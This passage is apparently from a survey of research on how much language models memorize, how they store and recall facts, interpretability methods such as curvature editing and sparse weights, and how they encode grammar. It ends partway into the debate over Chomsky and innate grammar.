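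To measure how much of this information a network has learned, researchers use its loss on the names and attributes and ignore the words in between. If a network has narrowed a person's birth city down to two equally likely options, it still lacks 1 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the city, so it has learned 6.6.

Networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters learned about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances per fact, they learned about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Attention layers can store facts too, since removing all the feed-forward layers barely reduced capacity after 1,000 appearances. After 100 appearances, however, removing them reduced capacity by more than a third.

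Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization by training networks on strings of random tokens. Such strings contain no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. The amount memorized is the information in the strings minus the network's total loss on them. As the number of strings grew, this amount rose and then leveled off. For a network with 6.9 million parameters, it stopped at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings, an average of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

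A third estimate is much lower, at about 0.8 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured this by training two-layer transformers on short equations with random answers.

The teams used different networks and training schedules, so the reasons for the gap are partly guesswork. One reason is probably that they counted different things. Morris and colleagues counted every token of a string. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their networks also had to learn sentence patterns and which attributes belonged to whom. Song and Ye counted only the answer to each equation, although their networks also had to tell apart thousands of similar equations. Training time also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, enough to go through each of 36,000 strings more than 50,000 times.

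All three figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may miss a more compact way to store the same data. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) treats the maximum as an open question. For facts about the world, 2 bits per parameter is the most relevant estimate, but it may be too high for models trained on web text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of useless text for each useful one, networks that saw each fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Starting each useful passage with a special marker raised this to half.

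### Far more text than storage

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 25 billion bits. Developers now train models of about this size on 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token carried only one bit, the text would contain about 600 times as much information as the model could hold.

This limits how far memorizing can lower the loss. If no passage occurs twice, memorizing text can save at most 25 billion bits, or less than 0.002 bits per token over 15 trillion tokens. Training lowers the loss by several thousand times as much, so almost all of the improvement must come from regularities shared across many texts.

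Loss on new text shows the same thing more directly. For the small model trained in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), loss on held-out text is about 3.9 bits per token, compared with 15.6 bits for giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability.

Repeated passages are an exception. Storing a 500-bit quotation that occurs 10,000 times in the training text saves almost 5 million bits, so learning famous quotations word for word is a good use of a model's capacity.

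A model has too little space to memorize most of the text, but that doesn't establish which regularities it learns. Word frequencies, stock phrases, grammar and an author's mood all make text more predictable. The model could also rely on shallow statistics, using 25 billion bits to store a table of 500 million common word sequences at 50 bits each.

It is also unclear whether a shortage of capacity makes networks learn general rules. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, loss on new text began to fall only once the training data exceeded the network's capacity. They suggest that a network that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, and so begins to generalize.

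Song and Ye report results that count against this as a general explanation. They trained networks on half of the division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and tested them on the other half. Small networks solved the new problems as soon as they had learned the training problems, even when they had ample room to memorize. Larger networks memorized first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking.

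Song and Ye think a network's delay in generalizing depends on whether it memorizes or generalizes faster. They timed how long each network took to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information, and how long it took to learn to solve new problems. Larger networks memorize much faster, and the delays began at roughly, though not exactly, the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. The task was division, which has a short, exact rule, unlike most of what people write about.

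### Rare facts and model size

A model has to store any fact that can't be worked out from anything else, and better training methods can't remove the need for space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li, is a test based on this idea, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many of them are about when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. A founding year takes about 9 bits to store, even if the model can guess the right few centuries.

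Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91), so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points. The number of facts a model stores could still grow in proportion to its size, because there are far more obscure facts than famous ones. A model with ten times as many parameters can hold many more facts, but they may cover only one more tier of the test.

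For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better (R² = 0.67) than the number active for each token (0.41). Allen-Zhu and Li had likewise found that networks with 32 experts stored nearly as much as ordinary networks of the same total size, though they used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time.

Newer models did no better on Li's test than older models of the same size, although they do much better on reasoning tests. This supports the view that facts take up space in the parameters in a way that skills do not.

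The test gives only a rough estimate of a model's size. The 90% band extends about threefold in either direction, so a model whose score corresponds to 100 billion parameters could have anywhere from about 33 to 300 billion. Li also dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. This removes ambiguous questions but makes the relationship between size and accuracy look tidier.

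### Stored but out of reach

A wrong answer may mean that a model never stored the fact, or that the question failed to bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tested 13 models on each fact in two ways:

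- **Stored:** the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, and either continues it or answers a question about it. Success at either task counts.
- **Known:** the model answers four questions without that text. Two ask in the order of the source (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). It has to get all four right.

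Each model answered every question eight times, and most of its gradable answers had to be correct. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this definition, but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of all the facts. For Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters reduced the share of facts they had not stored from 85% to 23%, but they could not recall many of the newly stored facts.

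Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

The definitions exaggerate the gap, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as unknown after one failure. The Wikipedia text, typically about 100 words, may also help a model guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. The results don't contradict Li's, because Li's hardest questions concern much more obscure things than most Wikipedia articles do.

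When models designed to reason in writing did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. None of these questions needs several steps of inference, so Calderon and colleagues think the reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored.

### The reversal curse

Some of these failures come from the order of the question. Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't name A when given B, which they called the reversal curse. In the newer test, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source and 74% when the order was reversed.

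The kind of matrix memory that Garcia and colleagues study gives one possible reason. If k, a vector of length 1, stands for Oasis and v for the Boardwalk, the stored product vkᵀ turns k into v. Given v, it returns

(vkᵀ)v = v(k · v)

which is close to zero if the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. To answer the reverse question from the same matrix, the network would need to store kvᵀ as well, and learning to predict "Boardwalk" after "Oasis" does not add it. Meng and colleagues' edits of the Space Needle's location failed in reverse in the same way.

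The reversal curse disappeared in multiple-choice questions. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models, and there was little difference for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A simpler explanation is that a model can answer multiple-choice questions with the fact in only one direction. A question about the Boardwalk lists Oasis among the options, so the model can start from each band and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk.

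### Sorting weights by curvature

A language model must learn regularities, but it also recites some passages word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) investigated whether it uses different weights for the two by examining the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction. A small step of size ε away from the minimum in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cε².

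The loss on a memorized passage has high curvature, because a small change to the weights that hold the passage can stop the model from reciting it. But each passage depends on its own direction in weight space, so the curvature along that direction is low when averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and zero for every other text, while another has a curvature of 1 for half of all texts. Averaged over a million texts, the first has a curvature of 0.0001 and the second 0.5. One would therefore look for memorized passages in directions with low average curvature.

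The experimenters applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model, and record the activations a entering a feed-forward matrix W and the gradients g of the loss at its output.
2. Find the main directions vⱼ in which the activations vary and the main directions uᵢ in which the gradients vary, with strengths μⱼ and λᵢ.
3. Rewrite the matrix as W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ. The average curvature for each component uᵢvⱼᵀ is approximately λᵢμⱼ.
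4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

They did this to two matrices in each of three layers, and then compared the edited model with the original.

| Task | Score after the edit (% of original) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
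| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16 |

On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on facts hardly changed for common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but dropped by 78% for companies and their chief executives.

These results suggest that facts and reasoning lie on a gradual scale rather than in two separate stores. The edit removes directions that few texts use, so it does the most damage to whatever depends on them. Facts depend on these directions more than reasoning does, and rare facts more than common ones. The result for arithmetic is harder to interpret. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate with a precise mechanism that other text seldom uses, and Merullo and colleagues can't tell which.

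The figure for recitation is partly a result of tuning, because the layers to edit were chosen by how well the edit suppressed memorized passages. Suppressing recitation may not require curvature, since removing components according to their size in the matrix, without any data, worked about as well in this model. Each component extends over the whole matrix, so deleting one changes nearly every weight a little. Memorized passages and general skills can therefore depend on different directions while sharing the same weights.

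### Splitting the parameters into components

Sorting by curvature ranks directions but doesn't show what each one does. Parameter decomposition is meant to split a network's parameters into parts that each do one job. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but splits weights instead of activations.

In the first version, by Braun and colleagues, each component was as large as the whole network. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it, training made the components add up to the original parameters while using only a few of them on each example. This took too much memory for large networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these components with smaller pieces, each the product of two vectors:

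W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

A second network learns to predict which pieces matter for each token. If a piece doesn't matter, removing it should leave the model's output unchanged, with or without removing other unimportant pieces. This requirement is stricter than only checking that the output stays the same when all the unimportant pieces are removed at once. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing either alone changes the output, so both count as important.

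Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method makes the test harder by searching for the most damaging combination of removals. They applied it to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, of which an average of 205, or 2%, mattered at any one token. Many were active on recognizable kinds of text. Pieces in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, which supports the suspicion that a head is not the natural unit of attention. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited pieces by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions.

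The decomposition is far from complete. Using only the pieces that matter for each token raised the loss from 3.9 bits to between 4.2 and 4.4, about the same loss the original model had after a tenth of its training. A long enough search also still finds harmful removals. The output stayed moderately close to the original after 20 search steps but was completely different after 160.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not test whether facts and rules use different pieces. However, at 2 bits per parameter, the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings could store about a million biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. Even if the model stores only a small fraction of that, 10,000 pieces are too few for each fact to have its own. Either many facts share a piece, or the decomposition omits rare facts, which might explain some of the increase in loss.

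### Models made mostly of zeros

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to interpret from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections as a result, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

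For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, which took only nine connections:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
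2. An attention head uses the first neuron's activity as a key to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's activity to the end of the string.
3. The copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A long list should dilute this average, so the mechanism predicts mistakes on long nested lists, and the model did fail to close them correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

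Even in sparse models, parts of the network have several uses. The neurons and attention channels that close strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. They also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce the most capable models.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one describable purpose across all the text a model handles. They removed one weight at a time, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.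 The rule also had to work on new text.

Of the nonzero weights sampled, 15% passed the test in Gao and colleagues' model, 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% in an ordinary model trained on the same stories, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. A weight could fail because its effect was too small to measure reliably, or because the language model missed a good description. Still, the test found a single describable purpose for very few weights in ordinary models, as one would expect if facts and rules share weights.

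## Sentence structure inside language models

Grammar is a good place to look for general rules because a model has to apply it to sentences nobody has written before. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". Linguists explain this with hierarchical structure, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. "The cabinet" is part of "to the cabinet", which is part of "the keys to the cabinet", and that whole phrase is the subject. The subject is plural because its main word, or head, is "keys".

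### A rule about structure and a rule about word order

A learner could get most English verbs right by making the verb agree with either the head of the subject or the last noun before the verb. Both rules produce "The keys are on the table". They can give different verbs only when another noun stands between the subject and the verb, so the natural test is to compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

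A sentence's total probability is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical, so a test of grammar has to compare alternatives in the same context. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, note that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only 2⁻⁵⁵, because the second has rarer words. When the context is the same, GPT-2 does well. It always preferred the right verb after plural subjects and did so 79% of the time after singular ones. People score 85% on this task.

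GPT-2's training data presumably included many sentences like the one about the keys. Futrell and Mahowald describe a stricter test by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained transformers on English-like text in which every verb was next to its subject. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table", so both rules fitted it perfectly. The trained models still preferred "is" in the second sentence, as the structural rule requires.

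The training task seems to affect which rule a network learns. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, contrast this result with that of earlier recurrent networks trained only to turn statements into questions. Those networks learned a rule based on word order, while language models trained on the same data learned the one based on sentence structure.

### Looking for trees in the activations

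A model that follows the structural rule might encode the structure of the whole sentence, or just whether the subject is singular or plural. To look for the whole structure, researchers use dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was", but the chef is the one out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one link away from "was" and "store" is four links away. The number of links between every two words is enough to redraw the tree, by joining the pairs that are one link apart.

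Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, searched for these distances in the activations of ELMo and BERT:

1. Take newspaper sentences with known dependency trees, and count the links between every two words.
2. Run the sentences through the model and save a vector h for each word.
3. Learn a single matrix B, the same for all sentences, that makes the squared distance between two transformed vectors as close as possible to the number of links.
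4. On new sentences, calculate all the distances and join the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The score is the percentage of true links in that tree.

For a sentence of n words, the quantity that training reduces is

(1/n²) · Σᵢⱼ | links(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Squared distances suit trees because each link can have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The path from "was" to "store" runs through "chef", "ran" and "to". If these five words have the coordinates (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the squared distance from "was" is 1 for "chef" and 4 for "store", which equals the number of links to each word.

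| Vectors given to the probe | True links recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| No vectors: join each word to the next | 48.9 |
| Average of nearby words' vectors | 51.7 |
| ELMo's word vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The structure occupies only a small part of the 1,024 dimensions in BERT-large's vectors. Letting B keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the score. A similar probe estimated a word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector. It found the main word of the sentence about 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the best baseline.

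Hewitt and Manning conclude that the models embed entire trees, which is generous given that the probe gets 82.5% of links right. A 20-word sentence has 19 links, so if errors were independent, the probe would get all of them right only 0.825¹⁹ ≈ 3% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, so the real figure should be higher, but many of the recovered trees must contain mistakes.

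### How much of the tree comes from the probe

The probe is trained on sentences whose trees are already known, so the structure it finds might come from the probe itself rather than the language model. The baselines answer the simplest version of this objection well. The probe transforms each word's vector separately and has no access to the words in between. When the vectors contain no context, it does worse than joining each word to its neighbor. Adding context with an untrained layer improves the result, but BERT-large still scores almost 23 points higher. In the same year, Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks with random labels to address a related worry, that a probe might memorize the label for each word.

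The probe might also rely on meaning, which is harder to rule out. In a sentence about a chef, some soup and cooking, one can guess most of the links between words without any grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested two kinds of probe on nonsense sentences with normal grammar, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Both did worse on these sentences with every model tested, and one lost an average of 15.4 percentage points.

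Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found a different weakness in probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes favored links between neighboring words. Accuracy on the link between subject and verb fell by about 40 percentage points when there were three words between them, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The predictability of the words made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the probes don't rely heavily on meaning, although this test used unpredictable real words rather than nonsense.

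The probes even struggled with sentences like the one that began this section. Given "The mouse by the cat moves", they produced a wrong structure more often than the right one, typically by linking the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse". Yet the similar-sized Llama-3-8B almost always chooses the right verb after phrases such as "The parents near the cars". So models probably don't use the tree that a probe recovers to choose a verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned from their training data to expect short links, or that a linear map distorts structure that the model encodes in a curved form. They also say that the models' own encoding may be wrong in places.

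### Words that make a relation harder to find

Some grammatical relations are much easier to recover than others. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well probes recovered each of 42 relations in five models, including GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probes did best on set phrases and passive auxiliaries, and worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Frequency alone can't explain this difference, because such links are about as common in the data as passive auxiliaries.

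Distance explains a large part of it. Another part depends on how varied the head words of a relation are, which the researchers measured with a version of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

H = −Σₓ p(x) · log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) · p(y)

Here p(x) is how often word x is the head of the relation, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. Two equally frequent heads with a similarity of 0 give an H of 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for each, and H is 0.15 bits. Each additional bit lowered the share of links recovered by about 8 percentage points, and variety and distance together accounted for 74% of the variation between relations.

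Vigneaux and colleagues take this as a measure of how far the models fall short of abstraction. A linguist's concept of "direct object" is the same whether the verb is "eat" or "postpone", but the models' encoding of a relation seems to depend on the particular words in it. When they tested a model trained on sentences with shuffled words, the probe recovered some of the easiest relations less well. They suspect that models learn the most formulaic relations by recognizing common word sequences. These results cover only what a linear probe can find, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that the models use the trees these probes recover.

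### One mechanism for several constructions

The evidence that models use the structure they encode is better for single properties. Hao and Linzen reversed BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs by editing its encoding of the subject's number, and Solinsky and Pakhomov did something similar in models that predict the next token. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applied this approach to a more abstract relation.

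In "I wonder what the lion ate", the object of "ate" is "what", which appears earlier in the sentence instead of after the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. The same relation occurs in sentences that otherwise look different. The experimenters wrote templates for seven constructions and paired each with a nearly identical sentence without a gap. The words in brackets show what should come next.

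| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked [.] | I know that the man liked [him] |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked [.] | I wonder if the man liked [him] |
| Direct question | Who did the man like [?] | Did the man like [him] |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked [was] | The boy and the man liked [him] |
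| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked [.] | It was clear that the man liked [the boy] |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked [was] | That the man liked [it] |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked [.] | Actually, the man liked [the boy] |

They then looked for a direction a in the activations of Pythia models that encodes whether a filler is still waiting for its gap. Let s be the vector at some position in the sentence with a gap, and b the vector at the same position in the sentence without one. The intervention replaces b with

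b + (s · a − b · a) a

This copies the value along a from s to b and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If a = (1, 0), s = (0.9, −1) and b = (0.2, 3), the new vector is (0.9, 3). Training adjusts only a, keeping the model's own parameters fixed, until the edited model continues "I know that the man liked" as if it had read "who" instead of "that".

A direction learned from some constructions also worked on constructions that were not used to learn it. In the one-clause sentences, this transfer was significantly stronger at every position than transfer to two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. The other contrasted verbs that take no object, like "ran", with verbs like "liked", so its correct continuations were the same as in many of the gap sentences. If the direction merely promoted a period over "him", it should have worked on this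 second control too.

However, transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, even within the same construction. In standard accounts, the choice between "who" and "what" does not affect the structure. As with the probes, the models' encoding of grammar seems to depend partly on the words that express it.

### Rare constructions

Rarer constructions tended to benefit most from directions learned on other constructions, and directions learned on more common constructions tended to transfer somewhat better. Boguraev and colleagues infer that a model develops a robust mechanism for constructions that are frequent in its training text, and reuses it for rarer constructions that resemble them. Pseudo-clefts, which are rare but resemble questions, benefited a lot from transfer. Topicalization, which is also rare but resembles little else, benefited surprisingly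 little. Relative clauses were the most common construction, yet directions learned on them transferred poorly. With only seven constructions and two clear exceptions, the trend is suggestive at best.

Other experiments fit the idea that, to learn a construction, a model needs examples of it or of a closely related one. Boguraev and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues on sentences in which one filler belongs to two gaps, such as "Which report did Ann file without reading?" Models trained on small bodies of text had difficulty with these sentences unless the researchers added enough examples to the training data. Linguists find such sentences interesting because people seldom hear them either. The result may not hold for models trained on trillions of tokens, because their training data contains far more of these sentences.

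### Grammatical features in many languages

If a model encodes "plural" as a grammatical category instead of a list of English endings, it might use the same feature for other languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested this in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of each model, along with a probe for each grammatical category in each language. Then they found the 32 autoencoder features that most affected each probe.

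For some categories, as many as half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the probes' accuracy on Llama to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%. The overlap was similar in both models, so the balanced training data made little difference. The autoencoders learned mostly from English text, so they may have missed features specific to other languages and exaggerated the sharing, though they reconstructed activations on other languages well.

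Removing features from a probe's input shows only what the probe depends on, so the experimenters also changed features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn a singular into a plural or the present tense into the past, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical categories, but some categories required changing more than one. The experimenters had to set the features to values well above those in normal text and tune them separately for each language, and the models sometimes produced gibberish. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

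### When grammatical features appear in training

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found that Pythia-1B learned subject-verb agreement early in its training on 286 billion tokens. After 128 million tokens, it chose between right and wrong verbs at chance, but by 4 billion, less than 2% of the way through, it was right more than 90% of the time. It apparently learned to handle irregular plurals such as "women" before it learned to handle sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb.

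To see what changed inside the model, they trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary for several stages of the model's training. This let them follow each feature from stage to stage. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would shift the model towards the wrong verb at each stage, then divided each estimate by the feature's total over all stages. The table shows the resulting shares for some features.

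| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model seems to begin with particular words and endings and move on to categories. A feature for prepositions could well help with agreement, since the noun after "to" in "the keys to the cabinet" can't be the subject. The features kept changing long after accuracy had leveled off, so a model may replace a crude method with a more general one without scoring better on the test. The researchers based the labels on their interpretations of the passages that activate each feature, and they estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing every feature.

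The same method gives less consistent results for other languages. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more features by the end of training. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared with the others concerned punctuation and brackets. Bayazit and colleagues point out that Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, so it may be useful for a model to represent them separately. BLOOM-1B is also much smaller than the models Brinkmann and colleagues studied, and might have learned less Hindi grammar.

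### How far this is from a grammar

Models encode number, gender, tense and the relation between a filler and its gap, and changing these encodings changes their output in the expected way. But a grammar in the linguist's sense is a finite set of rules that determines which of infinitely many sentences belong to a language and what structure each one has. Nobody has recovered one from a language model. Researchers have found one category or relation at a time, usually after deciding in advance what to look for. Futrell and Mahowald are optimistic about what linguists can learn from these models, but they say the structures inside them can be wrong and don't always generalize as people's do. They still regard linguistic theory as the best description of what speakers know.

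Grammatical rules apply again inside larger sentences. For example, a filler can belong to a verb in the next clause, as in "I know who the woman said that the man liked". When Boguraev and colleagues applied directions learned from one-clause sentences to sentences like this, the edits worked up to "woman", largely failed starting at "said", and recovered by "liked". The model processes words from left to right, and nothing before "said" indicates that a second clause is coming. The one-clause sentences contained no verbs like "said", so the failure in the middle may come from unfamiliar words rather than a separate mechanism for longer sentences.

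## Whether models' success shows anything about human language

Linguists disagree about whether grammar inside language models matters for the study of people. The dispute involves four claims that are easy to confuse:

1. Models use language well.
2. Models encode the structure of language.
3. Models learn language as people do.
4. The success of models refutes the theory that people are born with a grammar.

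Each claim needs different evidence. Models' writing is enough to show that they use English well. They do less well in some other languages. Ármannsson and colleagues, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article about language models and linguistics, report that no model they tested reliably matched native speakers' judgments about gender agreement in Icelandic. Probes and interventions provide evidence about what models encode. To tell whether models learn as people do, researchers have to compare how much language the two need, what they learn first and which mistakes they make. To refute the claim that grammar is innate, someone would have to show that a learner without innate grammar could learn what children learn from what children hear.

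### Piantadosi's argument against Chomsky

Noam Chomsky argues that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. In 1957 he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Probably neither had ever occurred in English, so he expected any statistical model to treat them as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical.

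In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Steven Piantadosi, who also defended the view that meaning is largely conceptual role, argues roughly as follows:

1. Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky's approach, held that nobody could learn grammar from the statistics of text without strong innate constraints.
2. Language models start without such constraints.
3. They have learned grammar anyway, and they encode grammatical structure.
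4. A trained model is itself a theory of language, because it makes precise predictions about what people say.

Piantadosi concludes that models undermine the case for innate grammar and are better theories of language than those of generative linguists.

Some generative linguists did make the predictions attributed to them in premise 1. Futrell and Mahowald cite Everaert and colleagues, who held in a 2015 review that statistical methods without built-in formal structure could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" In 2011, Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent networks could do much more than models that count pairs of words. These predictions were wrong. But the main argument for innate grammar is about what children can learn from the speech they hear, and language models learn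 from internet text.

Premise 2 is mostly right. Heinz and Rawski object that every architecture has built-in constraints on what it can learn. But transformers also learn Othello and planetary orbits, so their constraints are hardly specific to language. Premise 3 is well supported for particular categories and relations, though nobody has found a whole grammar in a model.

Premise 4 is the weakest, because a model can predict something accurately without explaining it. Critics compare language models to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, circles on circles that can reproduce any orbit if there are enough of them. Astronomers could predict orbits this way without learning why planets move. A modern example is the transformer that predicted the motion of planets almost perfectly without applying Newton's law.

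Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that some learner can acquire grammar from an enormous amount of text. Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, counts 3.5 million tokens as almost a year of a child's experience. At that rate, a child would need about 4 million years to hear the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Lidz and Howitt give a figure of 450 million years, which looks about a hundred times too high, but 4 million years still supports their point.

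### Shuffled, reversed and count-based English

Another objection is that a learner that can learn any kind of language can't explain why human languages are the way they are. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull made this argument in the *New York Times* in March 2023, writing that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Their article linked to a 2020 experiment by Mitchell and Bowers, in which recurrent networks learned subject-verb agreement even from partly reversed sentences.

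Transformers can't learn just anything. For example, ordinary training failed on the star-shaped graphs, although the rule was simple. Chomsky's argument depends on whether models have trouble with the same languages as people.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this on GPT-2, using the smallest version of the model. They altered a body of English text in three ways:

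- In shuffled English, the tokens of each sentence come in a different order. The order may be random, or it may follow a rule, such as one fixed order for all sentences of five tokens and another for all sentences of six.
- In reversed English, the tokens run backwards, either throughout the sentence or only after a marker at a random point.
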